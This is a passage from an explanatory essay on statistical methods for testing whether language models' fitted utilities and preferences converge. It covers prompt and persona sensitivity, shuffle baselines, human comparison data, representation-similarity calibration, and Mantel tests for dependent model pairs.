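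The country results also show a shared error that correction can't remove. All five models favoured richer countries more in the neutral context than in their own average across contexts, and poorer countries more in the video blog. In a study that used only the neutral prompt, this shared reaction would look like agreement between the models' preferences. In the utility experiment, the neutral context was the second most unusual of the five, after Reddit, so it is a poor substitute for an average.

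It is less clear whether the models' preferences themselves change. A model writing a Reddit post may choose what it expects such a post to contain, much as a novelist may give a character opinions the novelist rejects. Trhlik and colleagues say they can't distinguish this from a change in preferences. Either explanation has much the same effect on measurements of similarity, since a model may also answer the neutral question by guessing what the user expects.

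### One model playing different characters

Instructions to play a character can change a model's utilities far more than a writing task does. Gilg and colleagues fitted utilities over 6,000 tasks for Google's Gemma 3 27B in its default role and as six characters. The correlations between pairs of these seven sets of utilities ranged from +0.51, for a mathematician and a power-hungry strategist, to −0.27, for a slacker and an "evil" character. The default assistant's utilities had a slight negative correlation with the evil character's.

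These figures exaggerate how much an ordinary prompt matters. Gilg and colleagues chose these characters from a larger set they had measured, looking for clearly different preferences and treating characters as redundant if their correlation was above 0.75. Each prompt also explicitly describes the character's preferences, such as the mathematician's dislike of creative writing. But adding only "You are a helpful assistant" produced utilities over 200 tasks that had a correlation of 0.975 with those measured without it.

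The tasks are activities such as solving a maths problem or writing a story, so the results don't carry over directly to world events. But they show that one set of trained parameters can produce utility vectors that are nearly identical or mildly opposed, depending on the prompt. A similarity score between two models therefore compares the characters they play by default. If two developers train their models to play much the same helpful assistant, the models' utilities could be similar even if they would differ greatly in other roles.

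### Several orderings within one prompt

A model's preferences may also vary when the prompt stays the same. Chawla and colleagues tested whether one ranking plus noise can explain the choices of seven open-weight models. They used two factual tasks and two subjective ones, with 50 items each, and asked about every pair in four wordings and both orders.

The test relies on a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model picks x over y and y over z at least half the time, it should pick x over z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B broke this rule when choosing whom a runaway car should sacrifice. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Violations across the seven models were larger than a single ranking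 with the same noise for every item could produce, even when the wording and order were held fixed.

This rules out a simple Bradley-Terry model, but not necessarily the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues use, because theirs allows some outcomes to be noisier than others. Suppose x, y and z have means of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 2. The model then predicts that x beats y 92% of the time and y beats z 69% of the time, but x beats z only 83% of the time. So a single utility vector can break the rule in this model, but it can't produce a genuine cycle like the one with the athlete.

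Chawla and colleagues then compared how well different models predict held-out pairs. Their mixture of up to five rankings matched or beat a single Bradley-Terry ranking in most cases. The improvement was largest for the runaway car and for the half-lives of isotopes, and small or absent for city populations and jokes. This is decent evidence that one ranking is often not enough, but Chawla and colleagues didn't include a Thurstonian model with free variances in the comparison, and they note that related errors across items can look like several rankings.

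A single utility vector can be misleading in two ways when a model's answers come from a mixture of rankings. Suppose a model follows one ranking half the time and its reverse the other half. It then chooses each option in a pair equally often, so the fitted utilities reflect only noise, even though each answer followed a definite ranking. If the split is 70 to 30, the fitted utilities recover the more common ranking. The model would then have a perfect rank correlation with a model that always follows that ranking, even though it follows the reverse ranking in 30% of its answers.

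The data on the runaway car contain similar cases. Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B have similar overall rankings, but some of the separate rankings within them disagree. DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B have dissimilar overall rankings but share some of the separate ones. A score based on one vector per model still describes average choices correctly, but determining whether two models choose in the same way requires comparing their separate rankings or at least their choice probabilities.

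### Comparing differences between models with differences within them

These results suggest that a difference between two models means little unless it exceeds the difference within each model across prompts. To check this, researchers can fit each model under several prompts and compute two sets of correlations, one between different prompts for the same model and one between different models on different prompts. Using different prompts in both sets keeps a shared reaction to one wording from raising the correlations between models.

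Suppose model A has an average correlation of 0.90 with itself across prompts, and model B has 0.85. Even if their underlying preferences were identical, the expected correlation between them would be √(0.90 × 0.85), or about 0.87. An observed correlation of 0.86 would therefore be no evidence of a difference, while 0.60 would be strong evidence of one. How low the correlation must be to suggest a difference also depends on the subject. With the outcomes used by Trhlik and colleagues, a rank correlation of 0.88 between two models would suggest a real difference over the whole list, where a model's rankings in two contexts have an average correlation of 0.96. For the outcomes about human lives, 0.88 would not suggest a difference, because it is no lower than the average model's correlation with itself.

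The prompts have to match the claim. If they included one asking the model to play an evil character, almost no two models would differ from each other by more than each differs from itself. For a claim about models' default answers, rewordings and translations are enough. A claim about how models will choose when people use them for real work needs a range of tasks such as those Trhlik and colleagues tested. Their released data contain utilities for all five models in all five contexts, so other researchers can check whether Claude's preferences when writing a school essay are closer to its own when writing a Reddit post or to Mistral's when writing a school essay.

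## Baselines that a claim of convergence must beat

A model's correlation with itself is a rough upper limit on how similar two models can look. To claim convergence, researchers also need a null baseline, the similarity we would expect without the claimed effect. They can choose among several null baselines, and a score that easily beats one may fall short of another.

| Baseline | Explanation it rules out if the models score higher |
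|---|---|
| Random utilities | The models' preferences are unrelated |
| Utilities shuffled within categories | The models agree only on which kinds of outcome are better |
| Each choice's popularity among models | Two models agree only as much as any two models would |
| People answering the same questions | Models agree only as much as people do |

### Random utilities

The easiest baseline to beat assigns utilities to outcomes at random. Researchers can draw random numbers or shuffle one model's fitted utilities across the whole list of outcomes. Over all possible shuffles, the Pearson correlation with the other model's utilities averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of outcomes. For 500 outcomes, the standard deviation is about 0.045, so one shuffle in 20 gives a correlation above roughly 0.07.

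Almost any shared sense of good and bad is enough for two models to pass a test against zero correlation. Suppose a tenth of the outcomes are disasters, and both models rate disasters lower on average than the other outcomes, by 1.5 times the standard deviation within each group. If their utilities are otherwise unrelated, their correlation is about 0.17, nearly four standard errors above zero.

Mazeika and colleagues used this kind of baseline when they tested translations and rewordings. In the February 2025 version of their paper, they report no such baseline for the convergence result, either for the matrix of similarities between models or for the falling standard deviation. A baseline of random utilities would have made little difference there, because the similarities between strong models are surely far above 0.07.

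Two random rankings are a better baseline for pairwise agreement than a coin flip on every pair, which is too easy to beat. A ranking of eight outcomes determines all 28 pairwise choices, so the choices aren't independent. Models A and B from the eight-outcome example agree on 22 of 28 pairs. Two random rankings would agree on at least 22 pairs 3.1% of the time, compared with only 0.2% for coin flips.

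*Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) uses random rankings to test whether features of an item explain why models prefer it. The researchers shuffled the items 25,000 times, treated each shuffle as a hidden ranking, and used it to decide the same comparisons the models had faced. They recorded how often items with each feature won. The same procedure would suit a study of agreement between models, especially one that selects pairs adaptively, because it uses exactly the pairs the models were asked about.

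### Shuffling within categories

A stricter baseline shuffles one model's utilities only within each category, which preserves the category's average. A policy's utility can be swapped with another policy's but not with a disaster's, so the baseline retains any agreement between the models that good news is better than disasters.

Shuffling only within categories can reverse the conclusion about the same two models. The actual correlation between A's and B's utilities is 0.91. If we shuffle B's eight utilities freely, only 98 of the 40,320 possible arrangements have a correlation with A of at least 0.91, so the p-value is 0.002 and the similarity looks highly significant. If we shuffle only within good news, policies and disasters, 90 of the 96 possible arrangements reach 0.91. The models are then no more alike than we would expect if they agreed only about the categories.

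*UtilityBench* (2026) applies this test to how people and language models rate the consequences of errors. The ratings might agree only because some sources of questions involve higher stakes than others. The researchers therefore shuffled the models' scores among records with the same source and the same answerability (whether the question can be answered). None of 9,999 shuffles matched the observed rank correlation, which gives

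p = (1 + 0) / (9,999 + 1) = 0.0001.

Adding one to the numerator and denominator of the p-value counts the actual arrangement as one of the possible arrangements, so the p-value can't be zero. People and models agree about which errors are worse within a group as well as between groups. The test compares models with people, but it would work the same way for two models' utilities.

The result of a shuffle test depends on which outcomes are shuffled together. The models that Zhou and Ackerman tested almost always preferred saving more people of a given religion. If "lives saved" is a single category, shuffling destroys this shared order, and two models that agree on nothing else will pass. Shuffling the religions separately for each number of lives would be better. Models C and D, which had a correlation of 0.93 but disagreed about which of two groups to favour, would then fail, because the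 actual arrangement has the lowest correlation of the eight possible ones.

Narrower categories make the test stricter but leave fewer outcomes to shuffle within each one. A category with one outcome can't be shuffled, and one with two outcomes has only two arrangements. Researchers should choose the categories before they see the similarities, since a list of 500 varied outcomes can be divided in many defensible ways.

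### The popularity of each choice

Another baseline uses the choices of the whole field of models. Suppose that 95% of models choose the same option on 70 of 100 pairs and split evenly on the other 30. If a share p of models choose the first option, two models drawn independently match with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 90.5% for the 70 pairs and 50% for the 30, so the expected agreement is

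0.7 × 0.905 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78.

Two models that agree on 78% of the pairs are therefore not unusually similar. If they agree on 90%, they probably share something that other models don't, such as training data or a developer.

This baseline can't test whether the field as a whole has converged, because it takes the field's consensus as given. If all models made the same choice on every pair of options, the baseline would be 100% and no two models could exceed it. If every model chose at random, the baseline would be about 50% and a typical pair of models would match it. The excess over the baseline is zero in both cases.

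The average agreement between two models always falls slightly below the baseline unless the field is unanimous. Suppose the field in the example has 20 models, with 19 choosing the same option on each of the 70 option pairs and the models splitting ten to ten on each of the other 30. Average agreement across all 190 pairs of models is 77%, slightly below the 78% baseline because a model can't be paired with itself. Since this happens whatever the models prefer, a researcher who subtracts popularity and finds an average excess near zero has learned nothing about convergence.

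When estimating how popular each choice is, as when subtracting average utilities, it is best to leave out the two models being compared and their close relatives. Otherwise, if there are few models, two unusual ones would make the choices they share look popular.

### Three baselines in the One-Word Census

Parikh looked for special affinity between models in the One-Word Census, which asked 105 models to name a tree, a tool, a virtue and so on. "Oak" is a common answer, so two models both giving it is weak evidence of affinity, and the tests give more weight to rare answers. With a 5% threshold and no correction, about 273 of the 5,460 pairs of models would look significant by chance, so Parikh used a correction that limits the expected share of false positives among the flagged pairs to 5%.

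Parikh's first test flags 259 pairs of models that share rare answers more often than would be expected with a random partner. However, some models avoid the most common answer more often than others, and two models with this tendency will share rare answers more often even if nothing else connects them.

The second test accounts for how often each model avoids the most common answer. It flags 515 pairs, led by pairs from the same family, such as Llama 3.3 and Llama 4. The count can exceed the first test's 259 because the second test uses its own baseline rather than filtering those pairs. But models also differ in how uncommon their other answers are. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 avoids the most common answer, it gives the second or third most common 82% of the time. Microsoft's Phi-4 does so 18% of the time.

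Parikh's third test accounts for both habits and flags no pairs. But two models share too few rare answers in 96 categories for the test to have much power, so some pairs may still have a special affinity.

Pooling the pairs by family gives a clearer result. Parikh scored each pair of models on the uncommon answers they shared, again giving rarer answers more weight, and subtracted the average score between families from the average within them. The difference was 6.01. In 1,000 simulations that kept each answer's level of popularity but redrew the word itself, the difference averaged 2.66, with a standard deviation of 0.04. A shared tendency within families to give answers of similar popularity therefore accounts for a little under half of the difference, and the rest comes from models in the same family choosing the same words. The nearest neighbour was a model from the same family for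 56 of 93 models, compared with about 43 in the simulations.

A study of forced choices would need similar controls, because some models depart from the majority more often than others, and two that often depart will share more minority choices by chance. Pooling pairs by model family would also help, because a resemblance too weak to see in any one pair can be clear across dozens.

### Different answers to the same question

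Claims that models across the whole field have converged need a baseline from outside that consensus. The dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind", the claim that models' open-ended writing is strikingly uniform, shows how much the conclusion depends on the baseline. Jiang and colleagues turned models' responses into embeddings and treated a cosine similarity of 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Their baseline was pairs of responses to different prompts.

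Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of only about 0.11 between responses to different prompts, with 0.8 at the 99.95th percentile. But those responses might be about unrelated subjects, such as an imaginary religion and the effects of doubling the oxygen in the air. Any two writers who answer the same prompt and stick to the topic will beat this baseline, much as any two models that dislike disasters will beat random utilities.

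They therefore measured pairs of responses that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. To separate the ideas, they clustered the embeddings and, separately, asked a language model to label each response from its text.

| Pairs of responses | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas by clustering (50 prompts) | 0.72 | 32% |
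| Same prompt, different ideas by label (15 prompts) | 0.70 | 20% |

Most of the difference between 0.11 and 0.8 therefore comes from answering the same question in the same kind of prose. A gap remains, because Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of their same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8, which is 1.9 times the share found by clustering and 3.1 times the share found by labelling.

The comparison doesn't show that the remaining factor of two or three is the true amount of convergence. The 61.2% includes pairs that express the same idea, which the stricter baseline excludes. People also repeat each other's metaphors, so a varied group of human writers would exceed the baseline to some extent too. How much of the gap is unusual depends on how often people repeat each other, and neither team has usable data on that.

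Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that their baseline comes from models' responses, so it could include a writing style that all models share. Style seems to matter very little when the prompts differ, since two responses from the same model have a median similarity of 0.111, compared with 0.109 for responses from different models. But this comparison doesn't measure how much a shared style adds to similarity when the topic is the same.

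Another result from Jiang and colleagues has no baseline. They pooled 1,250 responses to a prompt from 25 models, found that the 50 most similar came from about eight models, and interpreted this as strong convergence between models. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that if it made no difference which model wrote a response, 50 random responses would come from about 22 models. If each model's responses resembled only each other, all 50 would come from one model. Eight lies between these extremes, and nobody has measured the number for 25 writers known to be diverse.

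### Why a claim about the field needs people

Models could agree because their training gave them similar values, or because the questions have answers that nearly everyone prefers. Comparing models only with other models can't distinguish between these explanations. People are a natural reference because their experiences and values vary widely.

In the earlier example, two models agree on 78% of 100 pairs, which is 28 percentage points more than coin flips would. If 90% of people make the same choice on each of the 70 easy pairs and people split evenly on the other 30, two randomly chosen people would agree on about 72% of the pairs. The models' agreement is only about 6 points above that baseline.

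The One-Word Census found that models' answers were much more concentrated than people's. For the human baseline, Parikh took each person's first answer from published surveys that asked people to list examples of a category. Across 20 categories, the most common answer accounted for an average of 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's. When the category was trees, 95% of the models' answers were "oak", compared with 31% of people's.

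Parikh cautions that this isn't a matched experiment. People listed as many examples as they could, while each model gave a single word. The wording also differed in six categories, which can change the answers a lot. "Diamond" made up 30% of the models' answers when they were asked for "a gemstone", but 88% when they were asked for "a precious stone", as in the survey. Parikh therefore reran those six categories with 44 of the models.

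The models also answered each prompt eight times, while each person counts once. To check whether this matters, Parikh gave each model one vote, its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with complete human data. The top answer received 75% of the models' votes and 34% of people's. The two groups had the same top answer in only five categories, so exaggeration of the most popular human choice doesn't fully explain the models' agreement.

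The people in these surveys were American undergraduates in about 2004. A more varied group would probably have given more varied answers, which would widen the gap. However, people can also look more uniform than models for reasons unrelated to how varied their thinking is, such as living in the same country. When asked to name a country, 66% of the people named the United States, where they lived, whereas the models spread their answers over several countries.

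Parikh also tested a simpler explanation, that models give whichever word is most common in written English. The models' most popular answer was also the one used most often in written English in only 14 of 96 categories. If models had picked from the same answers in proportion to word frequency, the most popular answer would have made up 12% of responses on average instead of 63%. Word frequency therefore can't explain the concentration, although it helps predict which answers appear at all.

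To build a matched baseline for preferences, researchers would give people the same forced choices in the same format. They should compare single answers with single answers, because averaging 20 answers from a model removes noise that remains in one answer from a person. They would also have to make sure that people wrote the answers. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online participants, but didn't use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

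### When the baseline rises with capability

A claim that models become more similar as they become more capable needs its own baseline, because the similarity expected by chance may also be higher for stronger models. The clearest example comes from research on internal representations, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to encode its inputs. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that these representations converge as networks become more capable, even between networks trained on images and networks trained on text.

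*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that two features of large networks can inflate the scores. Larger networks tend to represent each input with a longer list of numbers. For some measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), the score of two unrelated networks grows roughly in proportion to the length of the lists divided by the number of inputs. Larger networks also have more layers, and researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers. The more pairs they search, the higher the best match will be by chance.

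Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling. They mix up which caption belongs to which image, recompute the similarity for every pair of layers, take the maximum again, and repeat. The threshold τ is the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed, and the calibrated score is

calibrated = max( (observed − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 ).

Suppose that a pair of small networks and a pair of large ones both have a raw similarity score of 0.5, but τ is 0.05 for the small pair and 0.3 for the large pair. The calibrated scores are 0.47 and 0.29, so the small networks are more similar relative to chance.

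The researchers applied this calibration to 204 pairs, each with one language model and one vision model, using 1,024 captioned images. The correlation between the CKA score and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. For Procrustes distance, another global measure, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The researchers conclude that the apparent global convergence largely disappears, although both correlations remain positive.

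Local measures barely changed. One of them compares each image's ten nearest neighbours in the vision model with its caption's ten nearest neighbours in the language model and counts how many they share. Unrelated networks would share about 1% of neighbours however many numbers they use to represent each input, so there was little to correct. The correlation with capability stayed near 0.85.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the important difference between measures is whether they depend on distances, rather than whether they are local or global. The neighbour measure records only which inputs are close, while CKA also depends on how close they are. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that doesn't compare distances. It connects all the inputs in a tree with the smallest total length, then counts the links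 that two networks' trees share. After calibration, this score also generally rose with capability.

You et al. then gave less credit for a shared neighbour or link if the networks disagreed about its length. The local and global scores kept 86% and 83% of their original size under a lenient penalty, but only about 6% under a much stricter one. Both scores also rose less steeply with capability, which is more informative than the decline itself because a stricter penalty always lowers the score.

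This is good evidence that networks agree more about which inputs belong together than about exact distances. The evidence for global agreement is weaker than it looks, because this kind of tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. The new measure therefore contains much of the same information as the local one, and the two had a rank correlation of 0.968 over the 204 pairs.

### Applying these baselines to fitted utilities

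The census tests single words, the Hivemind dispute is about generated text, and Gröger, You and their colleagues study internal representations. None of this work tests how similar models' fitted utilities are, and it isn't clear that anyone has published such a test with a baseline stricter than random numbers.

Calibrating against shuffled data mattered for internal representations but would do little for utilities. Every model's utility vector has the same length, so the threshold from shuffling is about 0.07 for weak and strong models alike. After calibration, a matrix whose similarities rise from 0.2 to 0.8 would instead rise from 0.14 to 0.78. If researchers fit utilities under several prompts and report the prompt that makes two models look most alike, they should still make the same selection in the shuffled data.

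Measurement noise is a more plausible source of a false trend in utilities, because it lowers the scores of inconsistent models. Chawla and colleagues show how to build a baseline that includes noise. They fit a model with a single ranking, use its probabilities to generate 1,000 artificial sets of answers to the same number of questions, and recompute their measure of inconsistency for each set.

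The same approach could test the convergence trend. Researchers could start with artificial utility vectors that have pairwise correlations of 0.8, generate answers with each real model's level of inconsistency, and fit utilities to those answers. If the similarity between fitted utilities rose with exam accuracy, that rise would come from noise, and the real trend would have to be steeper to support convergence. The simulation covers only the kinds of noise researchers include, so it should also allow for models' reactions to particular wordings.

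Some evidence also counts against convergence in preferences across the whole field. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang and Diggans, 2026) had nine open-weight models generate distributions of preferences about air travel, restaurants and consumer products. Each model's most probable outcomes settled quickly under repeated sampling, but the models disagreed substantially across families and sizes. The choice of model affected the results more than the wording of the prompt did, so inconsistency within each model is unlikely to explain the differences. The models were standing in for survey respondents, which is a different task from choosing between world events, but the result is still a reason not to generalise from agreement about disasters and poverty to agreement about everything.

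### Pairs that share a model

Twenty-three models make 253 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent observations because each model appears in 22 of them. One model with unusual preferences therefore lowers 22 similarities. Treating the pairs as independent makes averages and trends look far more certain than they are.

Suppose each similarity is the sum of an overall average, a contribution from each of the two models, and an error specific to the pair. Suppose also that the standard deviation is 0.1 for the models' contributions and 0.05 for the pair errors. If we treat the 253 pairs as independent, the standard error of the average similarity is about 0.009. The correct figure is 0.042, more than four times as large, because the 253 pairs come from only 23 models.

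Resampling pairs of language models doesn't remove the dependence between pairs that share a model. *Where meanings converge and diverge* (2026), a study of how 81 languages divide up meanings, notes the same problem for pairs that share a language. Its main statistical model therefore estimates a separate contribution for each language, and a comparison of language models could do the same for each language model.

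The Mantel test, which the statistician Nathan Mantel published in 1967, handles the problem by shuffling models instead of pairs. For the matrix of 21 models in *Utility Engineering*, it would work as follows:

1. Compute the average exam accuracy of the two models in each of the 210 pairs, and correlate it with their similarity.

2. Shuffle the accuracies among the 21 models. Each model keeps all its similarities to the others but gets another model's accuracy.

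3. Compute the correlation again, and repeat this several thousand times.

4. Find the share of shuffles in which the correlation is at least as high as the real one, counting the real arrangement among them.

Because each model keeps its whole row of similarities, one unusual model affects the shuffled results as much as the real result. A pair's average accuracy is the right quantity here, because if models converge as they improve, two strong models should be more alike than two weak ones. Some researchers instead use the difference in accuracy, which tests whether models at the same level resemble each other, whether weak or strong.

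The basic Mantel test assumes that all the models are interchangeable apart from their accuracy, and model families violate this assumption. One remedy is to leave out pairs from the same family. In the matrix of 21 models, grouped by developer, this removes 55 of the 210 pairs. Another is to shuffle accuracies only within each family, which tests whether a family's stronger members are more similar to other models than its weaker members are. A third is to shuffle whole families, but four families have only 24 arrangements, so the p-value can't go below 0.042.

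Parikh used shuffles within families to test whether newer models give more conventional answers. Across 58 models from six developers, answers tended to become less surprising with successive releases (correlation −0.27, p = 0.042). But the releases include both large flagship models and small ones. When Parikh compared flagships only with flagships and small models only with small models, the correlation weakened to −0.12 (p = 0.42). The trend returned when Parikh left out Claude, whose recent releases had become less conventional, but Parikh chose that exclusion after seeing the data. A significant trend across developers can therefore depend on the mix of small and flagship models in their releases.

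Researchers can put an interval around an average similarity by resampling models as they would outcomes, with repeats allowed. They have to discard pairs of a model and its own copy, since these have a similarity of 1. About one pair in 23 is of this kind, and keeping them would raise an average similarity of 0.60 to about 0.62.

Resampling whole families also accounts for shared lineage, but it works poorly when there are few families. Four families give only 35 combinations, some of which contain a single family four times, so the resulting interval is only a rough guide. Adding models from new developers would improve it, but adding more from the same four wouldn't help much.

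All these methods require researchers to know which models are related, and developers don't always disclose this. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) tests whether two models are dependent by comparing their parameters, which must be public. It treats any two models descended from the same base model as dependent, including a fine-tune of another fine-tune. Most of its tests reliably separated related Llama models from unrelated ones, but one based on Jensen-Shannon divergence did not. Researchers can usually group closed models only by developer.

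Leaving out one family at a time is the simplest check and the easiest to interpret. Parikh recomputed each model's score without the other models in its family, and the new ranking correlated at 0.993 with the original. The largest changes were among OpenAI's GPT models, the biggest family, where GPT-5.6 Sol moved from 25th most unusual to 17th. The convergence matrix is probably more sensitive to leaving out a family, because Llama models make up so much of it. Without them, it would have 13 models and 78 pairs, and only two of the top five models would remain.
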